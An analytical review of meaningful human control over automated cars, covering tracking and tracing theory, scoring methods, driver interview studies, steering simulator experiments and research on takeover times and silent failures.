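An automated car is following a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The driver wants to get past and the cyclist wants plenty of room, but the law forbids crossing the line. The tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons without specifying whose, so it does not settle what the car should do.

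Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a partial answer for traffic, which is that automated cars should always obey the traffic rules and should sometimes follow unwritten conventions that protect road users' interests, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave the rest to a "societal process of normative decision making" that nobody can or should standardise once and for all. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) treats this openness to human reasons as a strength and argues that tracking is a suitable basis for guidelines on routine situations where the right behaviour is unclear.

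A theory of control can reasonably leave some moral questions about overtaking open. The drawback, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept, is that two people can agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control, because they disagree about which reasons it should follow.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that even if everyone agreed on which reasons matter, those reasons may not favour any single action. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better but that the two are not exactly equal, so tossing a coin seems wrong. Kozlovski argues that a moral operational design domain does not solve this problem, because several acceptable options can remain inside it, and that the scale of reasons does not solve it either. He leaves possible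 solutions to later research.

His objection makes little difference to the motorcyclist's case, where no reason could justify steering towards the rider. It matters more when engineers decide how much a car should slow down before every blind bend. Slowing down delays many people by a few seconds and slightly reduces a serious risk to a few. The reasons on each side may not determine a single speed, but the engineers still have to program one.

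### Alignment and control

One objection to tracking is that a car can do what someone has reason to want without being under that person's control. A bus, for example, takes its passengers where they want to go, but they do not control it. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the "alignment problem", the problem of getting machines to act on the right reasons.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues answer that they are offering "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". On their view, control can rest on a reliable connection between people's reasons and the system's behaviour, such that the system would behave differently if the reasons were different. It need not consist mainly of causing each movement. If a lawmaker lowers a speed limit and every automated car slows down, it makes sense to say that she has some control over them. But a well-designed car would also respond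 to the motorcyclist's reasons for wanting to stay alive, and that would not put him in control of it or make him responsible for what it did. So tracking cannot show by itself who is in control.

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what kind of reasons a system should track. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. A driver who wrongly believes the road is clear when a motorcyclist is in it has a motivating reason to keep going but a normative reason to brake. A car that tracked the driver's motivating reason would keep going and hit the motorcyclist.

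Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mostly write about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. People with severe addictions have plenty of motivating reasons, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop. If meaningful human control takes its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza's account, it has to be about good reasons, as theirs is.

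He then argues that this creates a difficulty:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its supporters give tracking an important role in answering that question.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

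An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. My reason to visit my mother is agent-relative if it is that she is my mother, and agent-neutral if it is only that the visit would produce some happiness. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On their view, the reason to spare the motorcyclist applies equally to the driver, the engineers and the regulator, so finding that the car did not respond to this reason does not show which of them should answer for the collision.

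Veluwenkamp sees three ways to avoid this problem. Supporters could reject agent-neutral theories, which many people would be reluctant to do. They could return to motivating reasons, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use only tracing to assign responsibility. He prefers this last option. It fits the motorcyclist's case well, because supporters could still use tracking to work out what was wrong with the car's behaviour, and then use tracing to identify the people who should answer for it.

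Kozlovski doubts that cars should follow only normative reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he plans to gamble with his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for an adult's choices is itself a normative reason, and a strong one when the machine is a car. Even so, Kozlovski has shown that it is risky to tell engineers to "follow good reasons", because they might take this as permission to overrule people for their own good.

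*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) grants that Veluwenkamp's worry is real for any version of the theory that bases responsibility on tracking alone. This limits the worry's reach, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required tracing from the start. But Veluwenkamp quotes a 2018 paper on lorry platoons in which some of their collaborators, Calvert and colleagues, made drivers fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle fully responds to their intentions. The car in the invented case would have responded to its steering wheel at once, so if "intentions" meant only steering and braking, its helpless driver would be fully responsible.

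### Blame, prevention and shares of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend the tracing condition to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm before it happens, not just to identify someone to punish. This may require new training and licences for drivers as well as new rules on liability. A company could not meet the condition merely by naming a "responsible person" for each model. Kozlovski makes the same point about the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not satisfy the condition. The person would also need proper training and a system that made it possible to act on that responsibility.

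The formal condition is weaker than these explanations of it. It covers what a person understands, or could have understood, but not what they can change. A head of safety who reads every test report, and knows that riders will blame her, meets both requirements even if she has no power to delay a release. She would be as badly placed as the driver. The rule that ability and authority should match responsibility closes this loophole, so designers have good reason to apply it to managers as well as drivers.

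Even a complete account of who met which condition would not determine how much responsibility each person bears. Several people can be in control of one system to different degrees, and the person who satisfies tracing may not be the one whose reasons the system tracks. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the exact amount and nature of each person's responsibility "beyond the scopes of the theory", since it also depends on philosophical, cultural and social questions. Suppose the driver knew about the problem with motorcycles and looked away anyway, while the safety manager also knew and had the power to delay the release but did not. Both would have understood the danger and their own responsibility for it. An insurer splitting the motorcyclist's hospital bill between them would need another way to work out the shares.

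## Measuring whether a vehicle is under meaningful human control

Several researchers have tried to measure how much control people have over automated vehicles, though nobody has a formula for dividing responsibility between a driver and a safety manager. Automated driving may have seen more of this applied work than any field except autonomous weapons, according to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Much of it comes from Delft University of Technology, where some of the same people developed the theory. Santoni de Sio and colleagues concede that ideas such as responsibility "are not meant to be quantified" and will always be partly qualitative. A score can still be useful, as long as it drops when people lack control.

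### The evaluation cascade

The traffic engineer Simeon Calvert and his colleagues proposed a scoring method for tracing called the evaluation cascade. It belongs to a wider effort to make control traceable. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, divided such systems into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that an analyst could follow the chain of control through them. In the cascade, an assessor gives each agent involved with the car a score from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

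1. how far the agent exerts operational control, meaning steering, accelerating and braking
2. how far a human is involved
3. how well the agent understands the system and can use it
4. how well the agent understands their own moral responsibility for it

For each aspect the assessor keeps only the best score, on the reasoning that one person who performs an aspect perfectly may already guarantee control. The assessor then works down the list with a running score, which can fall but never rise. If best(k) is the highest score that any agent gets on aspect k, and R(k) is the running score at that point, then:

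R(1) = best(1)

R(k) = min( R(k − 1), best(k) ) for k = 2, 3 and 4

The final score, R(4), is the lowest of the four best scores, so the order of the aspects affects only the running scores.

The published example is a car that either a human or the software can drive. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe its driver as inattentive and struggling to take back control. The car scores 5, 4, 2 and 2 on the four aspects, and its overall score is the lowest of these, 2 out of 5. Something is clearly operating the car, but nobody understands well enough what it will do in practice or what their own moral role is.

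Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave it unclear whether the assessor should score only humans or software too. They take the best score from "all human agents", yet in the example they credit the 5 and the 4 to the car's automated control system. If only humans count, a driverless taxi scores 0 for operational control, and its final score is 0 however well its engineers understand it. That would contradict the theory, under which people can control a car without operating it. If software counts too, the score for operational control will nearly always be high, because somebody or something is always steering.

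### When knowledge and control belong to different people

Suppose an assessor applies the cascade to the motorcyclist's case. The driver can turn the wheel but has no idea that the car misses motorcycles, and has never thought about who would be to blame if it hit one. An engineer at the manufacturer knows both things but is nowhere near the car. With made-up scores, the table might look like this:

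| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Best score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3. Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. Understanding of own responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The car gets the highest score even though it hits the motorcyclist, because the method uses the best score across people. The result doesn't show that nobody had both the knowledge and the means to stop the car.

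If the two scores in the last row change places, so that the engineer leaves responsibility to the driver, tracing fails, but the best scores stay the same and the car still gets 5 out of 5. The cascade therefore can't be defended on the grounds that it measures only tracing and that the engineer, with the original scores, meets both requirements for tracing.

This division between people is realistic. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California two months later. They did not use the cascade, and judged drivers and designers separately. They thought the drivers could be expected to know that others might hold them responsible, but probably did not appreciate what the car could do or how poorly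 people monitor automation. The designers knew the cars' limits. The Uber car, for example, determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that it had to brake, but its emergency braking was disabled and it could not alert the driver. Yet the designers seemed not to see themselves as responsible, since their companies used disclaimers to pass responsibility to drivers. Neither group met both requirements, but an assessor who combined the designers' knowledge with the drivers' sense of responsibility would have given these cars a good score.

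The evidence about the designers is thin. A disclaimer states a company's legal position, and its engineers may privately feel very responsible. Calvert and colleagues also base their conclusion about Level 1 to 3 cars in general on only three crashes, and in two of these they did not know what the driver had been doing.

The assessor could repair the cascade simply by first taking the lower of each person's scores for aspects 3 and 4, then choosing the person for whom that lower score is highest. When the driver scores 1 and 5 and the engineer scores 5 and 1, each has a lower score of 1, so the car gets 1 out of 5. To catch the case in the table, the assessor would also have to include each person's power to change what the car does, such as by steering it or delaying its release.

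Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts about the cascade in an online discussion about firefighting robots. Most found it valuable, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. But one objected that a single final score loses information, and the others agreed that looking at the running score for every aspect is better. In the table here, all four running scores are 5, so the assessor also has to keep each person's scores. The experts also opposed setting a pass mark, since the scores are subjective and the aim should be to get them as high as possible. This makes the cascade more useful to a designer comparing two versions of a car than to an authority that has to approve or reject one.

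### Scoring how a car responds to reasons

Tracking needs a different kind of measurement, because it concerns the car's behaviour. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a mathematical model that Calvert and Mecacci built in 2020. The two listed components such as the vehicle, the driver and the road, and worked out how these connect human reasons to the car's movements. They then wrote equations for the connections they needed in one example, where a highly automated car on an urban road gradually learns how to overtake a cyclist. The car adjusts its behaviour to serve two reasons, traffic safety and arriving on time.

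The model therefore quantifies how well a way of overtaking serves those two reasons, and how different parts of the system affect the result. Some of its equations rest on assumptions because there is too little evidence about matters such as how drivers learn. Calvert and Mecacci could not write an equation for how society's values influence the level of acceptable risk. This is a serious omission, because those values should help determine how much delay is worth accepting to give the cyclist more room. Without them, a car could do well in the model by striking a balance that most cyclists would reject.

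Tests such as *CARE-Drive*, which state a reason in words, work for driving models of any design. But a model may respond sensibly to a description of a motorcyclist and still fail to detect one on the road.

Judging a car by its behaviour has a further weakness, because a car that gives a cyclist plenty of room may be responding to the wrong thing, as the software that recognised wolves by the snow was. Suryana's 2026 Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, defends a similar proposition about people, that nobody can fully understand a person by observing only their behaviour, although many critical judgements rely on it. Another of Suryana's propositions is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". The experts on firefighting robots likewise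 saw such control as a matter of degree.

### What Tesla drivers report

Drivers know things about their cars that are missing from crash reports, such as how often a car brakes for no reason. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems, after excluding four interviews held in German. Meaningful human control did not come up in the interviews, which lasted 78 minutes on average, so the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. For each passage, they judged whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver had felt safe or trusted it.

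Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did best. In more than 80 percent of the passages about each, the feature worked as described and the driver felt good about it. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. One driver was grateful when the car braked for a vehicle the driver had not seen, while another had to take over to avoid hitting a piece of wood at highway speed. Several complained of "phantom braking", when the car brakes with nothing in front of it. No driver felt good about a feature that had failed, and some features alarmed drivers even when they worked, for example when a car kept to its lane but passed very close to parked vehicles.

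In these results, a contented driver counts as a sign of good tracking, which can be misleading. One participant trusted the car to stay in its lane and so no longer paid close attention to its position. Suryana and colleagues count this reduced mental workload in favour of lane keeping. But if the feature failed silently, this driver might be slow to notice.

Their test of tracing has a bigger problem. They treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla's guidelines do so, and then asked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and their answers depended on their confidence and which of the two systems they used. The questions about hands and alertness were supposed to measure knowledge, but they measure obedience. A driver could hold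 the wheel on every journey without learning that the car misses motorcycles. Because the study began with Tesla's division of responsibility, it could not have shown that an engineer or a manager should be responsible for the car.

The participants were probably not typical drivers either. The researchers found them mainly through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had picked the users of Full Self-Driving Beta partly by their safety scores.

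An earlier analysis of the same interviews shows that drivers can feel safe even when the car does not do what they want. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) compared how the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes and kept in lane with what the driver wanted it to do. In all 37 passages in which drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted, but this was also true of 13 of the 54 passages in which they felt safe.

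Some of those 13 mismatches were harmless, such as a car that kept its indicator on longer than a human driver would. In others, drivers felt safe because they were ready to step in. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking. This driver may well have had real control, since tracking depends on the car and the driver together. So although feeling unsafe is a useful warning that something is wrong, feeling safe is weak evidence of control, because a driver who has not seen the motorcyclist will feel safe until the last moment.

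### Shared and traded steering

George and colleagues used their simulator to measure how fast people reacted, which interviews cannot show, as well as how they felt. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, so they could steer but not brake. In each run, which took a little over 90 seconds, they had to overtake slower cars and motorcycles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

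After some practice, each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it. Every automated run included one silent failure involving a motorcyclist. In four of these runs, the driver and the car shared the steering. Both could push on the wheel at once, so the driver could feel how the car was steering and continuously correct it. In the other four, they traded the steering, with the car in control until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely. The car gradually resumed steering after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

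The two arrangements led to different behaviour:

| Measure | Traded compared with shared steering | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the silent failure | Longer | 1.33 |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Harder | 0.57 |
| Smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Shorter | −0.35 |
| Number of times the driver took over | Fewer | −1.37 |

Drivers with shared steering reacted sooner and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. George and colleagues found no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how far it strayed from its programmed path.

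Part of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers defined a reaction. It began when the driver's push conflicted with the car's under shared steering, but when the driver gained authority over the wheel under traded steering. They also counted takeovers differently in the two arrangements. The margin from the motorcyclist doesn't depend on these definitions, so it is better evidence for shared steering, although the difference was smaller and statistically weaker (p = 0.03).

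After each automated run, participants rated statements about control, mutual understanding, cooperation, responsibility, safety and trust from 1 to 10. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between these ratings and the participants' behaviour but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The car had no actual understanding of the driver, since it followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore improve its ratings by making the wheel push back more gently, even if the car became no better at detecting hazards such as motorcycles.

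Contrary to what George and colleagues had predicted, drivers who reacted more slowly to the silent failure tended to report a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). One possible explanation is complacency, in which people who feel in control relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared steering produced both a stronger feeling of control and faster reactions. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control than a small, early one. But their comparison of steering types does not rule out complacency. Their statistical model already adjusts for the type of steering, so complacency could still explain the differences among runs of the same type.

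The link could also be a coincidence. With 15 tests at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 would appear significant by chance if no links existed. A common correction would lower the threshold to about 0.003. The link between steering conflict and feeling understood would still be significant, but the link between slow reactions and the feeling of control would not.

Participants felt responsible under both arrangements, with no significant difference in their ratings. George and colleagues had told them they were responsible, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel so, even though the system's flaws may have made it hard for them to fulfil their role. People in a moral crumple zone may therefore agree with those who blame them. But the participants' written answers suggest the feeling varies with the situation. Some felt less responsible on quiet, straight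 roads, and one did when the wheel forced the car into a movement.

George and colleagues meant the study mainly to try out a method, and they advise against generalising from it. The participants were few and similar to one another, and they may have taken more risks because nobody could get hurt in the simulator. Both steering systems were basic versions without warning sounds. The study measured each complicated idea with a single question and covered only the driver, leaving out the engineers and regulators who also exercise control. Failures were also far more frequent than on a real road. Participants met eight in about 14 minutes, after a warning, so the experiment cannot show how they would react to the first failure in a year of uneventful driving.

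### Feeling in control and being able to prevent a crash

George and colleagues warn that a driver may feel in control while having little ability to affect what happens. Their data give no reason to think that the feeling and the ability are linked. They had expected drivers who kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist to feel more in control, but found no evidence of this (slope 0.03, p = 0.62).

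The feeling still matters, since people who do not feel that they caused something are less likely to accept responsibility for it. But it does not determine whether blame is fair. In the motorcyclist's case, that depends on whether the driver could have turned the car away in the second and a half available, and a driver who felt helpless or confident could have been mistaken.

Verhagen and colleagues discuss an operator's hit rate, which comes closer to measuring this ability. It is the share of necessary interventions that the operator makes. A driver who corrects eight silent failures out of ten has a hit rate of 80 percent. Two of their experts thought that the hit rate mattered for meaningful human control and that unnecessary interventions did not. That may be true of a firefighting robot that is waiting for a decision, but a driver who brakes hard for no reason on a motorway can cause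 a crash.

The reasons for the misses matter as well. All five experts agreed that misses by an overloaded operator indicate a lack of meaningful human control, because the system demands more than the person can give. They also said investigators need to know why an operator was unaware of a problem. If the operator had no means of noticing it, a designer may be responsible, or there may be a responsibility gap. Two experts warned against drawing conclusions from a single outcome, because a person in control can still make a mistake.

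For a car like the one in the invented case, this suggests testing many attentive drivers rather than asking one driver how the journey felt. Researchers could stage the same silent failure on the same bend and count how many drivers avoid the motorcyclist. If nine out of ten do, a driver who fails should be able to explain why, but if only one in ten does, a failure is better evidence about the car than about the driver. One of the experts proposed a similar test of understanding, in which operators predict what a robot will do and researchers check the predictions. Researchers could also ask drivers beforehand whether the car will notice a motorcycle on the bend, which would be a firmer basis for judging the third aspect of the cascade than an assessor's opinion.

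## How drivers supervise automation and take back control

To save the motorcyclist in the invented case, the driver has to complete five steps in about a second and a half:

1. Notice the motorcycle, or notice that the car is turning towards it.
2. Understand that the system is not going to correct itself.
3. Decide whether to steer, brake or do both.
4. Act, which means having hands and feet in the right place.
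5. Stabilise the car, so that it does not swerve into oncoming traffic or off the road.

### What can go wrong at each step

Hazards are hardest for drivers to notice when something hides them. In one simulator scenario used in *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The vehicle is visible from about 70 metres away, but a driver who does not treat it as a warning will not notice the hazard until the pedestrian appears.

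A driver who sees a hazard, such as a motorcycle, may still wrongly assume that the car has detected it too, and realize the mistake only when the car fails to react. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found signs of this on real roads. They measured "looming", which is the speed at which a car closes on the vehicle ahead, divided by the gap between them. They used a model of human braking to estimate what the looming would have been if a person had been driving for the previous second. The odds of the assistance disengaging in the next quarter-second were about 20 percent higher for every 0.01 per second by which the actual looming exceeded this estimate. Including this difference improved their predictions only slightly, so drivers must respond to other things as well. But the result fits the idea that people step in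 when the car brakes later than they would have, after some of the gap has already been lost.

Other road users complicate the decision. On an empty road a driver can simply brake, but a lorry close behind may make steering the better choice. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in a meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, and found that people took longer to take over when they had to consider the traffic around them.

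Holding a device such as a phone delayed the act of taking control by an average of 1.33 seconds in the studies that tested it. Some drivers also take control too early. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?* (2021), between 17.9 and 25.6 percent of participants who were busy with another task took the controls before looking back at the road, so for a moment neither the driver nor the car was monitoring it.

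When a driver takes back control, stabilising the car can take longer than all the earlier steps together. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) reports 540 simulated takeovers in which drivers needed an average of 3.12 seconds to press the button that returned control to them, and another 3.89 seconds to stabilise the car. The slowest needed 21.2 seconds to stabilise it. Most takeover studies omit this step because they measure only the time to the driver's first input.

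### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Those people also get less practice, because the machine does the routine work. A supervising driver may do almost no steering for an hour and then have to make an emergency swerve.

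Zhang and colleagues found that recent practice makes takeovers much faster. People took back control a full second faster the second time than the first, a large gain when the average is under three seconds. Drivers on real roads seldom get this practice.

Attention also declines when there is little to do. George and colleagues link this decline to drivers switching from active control to passive monitoring, which leaves them too little mental work to stay engaged. A person steering an ordinary car has to watch the road because the car soon drifts if they don't, while a driver supervising automation can usually look away for ten seconds without consequence.

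Drivers' trust grows with each uneventful journey, partly for good reason, since each one is evidence that the car is reliable. But it is weak evidence about rare failures. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) quotes Guy Mangiamele, who directs the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing, saying that a system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making an error. If errors come at random and average one per 1,000 miles, a driver has a 61 percent chance of covering 500 miles (about 800 km) without seeing any. Most drivers would find those 500 miles reassuring, although the risk of an error in the next mile would be the same as on the first day.

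Drivers can also be wrong about whether the system is on. Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years when he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming that the system was steering, and crashed into oncoming traffic. He took full responsibility and said he had learned "you can't ever have zero worries".

The car can also cause the error. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2022 crash in which a Level 2 system took a car on to a curved motorway exit without slowing down, then switched off without warning. The driver reacted just before the car hit the guardrail. Li and colleagues blame over-reliance on the system, which seems only partly fair, because even an attentive driver would have had to work out that the system had stopped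 steering.

### Takeovers after a request

A takeover request makes it much easier for drivers to notice that they need to take over. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants, most of whom had received a request. They measured the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

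The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to take rather than how long they needed. Urgency explains much of the remaining variation, with averages of 2.25 seconds in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no immediate danger. Takeovers were also about 1.4 seconds faster with sound or vibration than with a purely visual signal, though few studies tested this.

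A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies had a different result for urgency. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) associated urgent requests with takeover times 36.7 percent longer. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues' measure of urgency depends largely on how much time the driver had, whereas Sekadakis and Yannis treated the time available as a separate factor. Both papers found that people respond faster when they get an alert and more slowly when they have more time.

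A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. Short notice makes drivers hurry and is also dangerous in itself.

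At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second, so small differences in time become long stretches of road:

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | Average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis | 75 metres |
| 7 seconds | A common amount of notice in experiments | 194 metres |
| 10 seconds | A more generous amount of notice | 278 metres |
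| 19.8 seconds | Longest average takeover time in the meta-analysis | 550 metres |

The automation should still be driving the car safely over this distance after a takeover request, but after a silent failure the car may be heading for a collision the whole way.

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much notice a car should give. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers needing much longer than the mean. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) give the same warning about the 129 studies, because each data point is already an average and conceals the outliers, who are the people who crash. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

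Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice to take over, depending on the situation and on what they count as a good takeover. Seven seconds is a common choice, but some studies suggest it is too short for most drivers. If the request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Their solution is to adjust the notice to the driver and the road:

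notice = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended notice left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of that. In the total of 8.65 seconds, a car travels 240 metres at 100 km/h and 312 metres at 130 km/h. It can give that much notice of a motorway exit because the exit is on the map, but it would have to detect a fallen load from that far away. The method also requires the car to predict how quickly the particular driver will react, which is hardest for the slow minority who most need the extra time.

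### Silent failures

Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected come from experiments without a request. In studies that tested both conditions, people took over 0.58 seconds faster on average with a request. Across all the studies, people took over slightly faster without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), but these experiments differed in other ways, and participants in Level 2 studies were often watching the road already.

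Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied the severity of the failure. Their simulated car followed a bend until a steering error made it drift towards the edge of the road, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. Participants had to take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. On average, their results followed a simple rule, with all times in seconds:

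time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

When the car would have left the road after 4.7 seconds, the average driver took over after 2.7 seconds, with 2.0 seconds left. Drivers reacted 0.64 seconds later for each extra second they had, so only about a third of the extra time added to their safety margin. A gentle drift is therefore less safe than it looks, because people are slower to notice it.

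These drivers left the road in only 0.25 percent of trials. They knew their job was to catch errors, and every 15-second trial contained one, though it was sometimes negligible. Even so, the model that Mole and colleagues built from the results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads.

Variation in each driver's own reactions accounted for about 61 percent of the spread in the model's predictions, and differences between drivers for about 35 percent. The same driver may catch an error easily one day and barely catch an identical one the next, so one slow reaction is weak evidence that someone is a bad or careless supervisor.

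Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers outside the laboratory, from 364 drivers. They used software called openpilot, which either drove the car itself or recorded what the factory system did. After they excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, 6,206 takeovers remained. Some of the recordings came from openpilot users, who are probably more interested in the technology than most drivers.

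In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), and in 78.5 percent of cases it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Half of the conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five. A record that the driver was "in control" may therefore cover the most dangerous part of the event.

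However, a falling time to collision does not prove that the driver braked badly. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the car in front keeps a steady speed, constant braking at just over 1.25 m/s² is enough to avoid hitting it, but the time to collision rises immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes at 2 m/s² will have 15 metres to spare, even though the time to collision falls at first.

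That explanation fits the more serious cases less well. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40 percent of these, the time to collision fell below two seconds after takeover. In about 30 percent, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing, late or wrong in the recorded signals. This is consistent with a silent failure, but the recordings do not establish which part of the car was at fault.

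Li and colleagues tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed track, using scenarios based on the motorway-exit crash and on a collision with a construction vehicle. Neither car issued a takeover request, although the systems gave warnings in some scenarios. Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over steering and 4.12 seconds to take over braking. These figures are uncertain because they come from two experienced drivers who knew the procedure and were following rules about when to intervene.

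Showing drivers what the car has detected can make its failures easier to notice. Wang, He and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some saw coloured boxes around detected objects projected onto their view of the road, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. Drivers who saw the boxes could tell that the car had missed a pedestrian if that pedestrian had no box. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, which in turn seemed to improve their takeovers, while the planned path increased trust the most.

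It is doubtful that more trust helps when the car is about to hit someone. The boxes also require drivers to notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing a flashing light. Only about a dozen of the 48 people tried each of the four displays. Still, the approach addresses the most likely failure of the driver in the motorcyclist example, which is not realizing that the car hasn't seen what the driver can see.

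### The Level 3 handover

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for handing control back to a human. It covers automated lane-keeping systems that can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The rural road in the invented case would not qualify.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Some demands concern events known in advance, such as the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. Others concern events that are only expected at some point, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. In either case, the system must keep driving safely during the handover and suspend anything unrelated to driving on the car's own screens. It also controls equipment such as the wipers and lights to help the driver resume. The driver can override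 the system at any time.

Pausing a film on the dashboard screen gets the attention of a driver who is watching it, but it doesn't interrupt one who is using a handheld phone, the distraction that added 1.33 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

If the driver does not take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may also do so after a severe fault. Possible stopping places include a hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's current lane. Stopping in a live motorway lane is risky, but it may be the best option if the car cannot continue and the driver has passed out.

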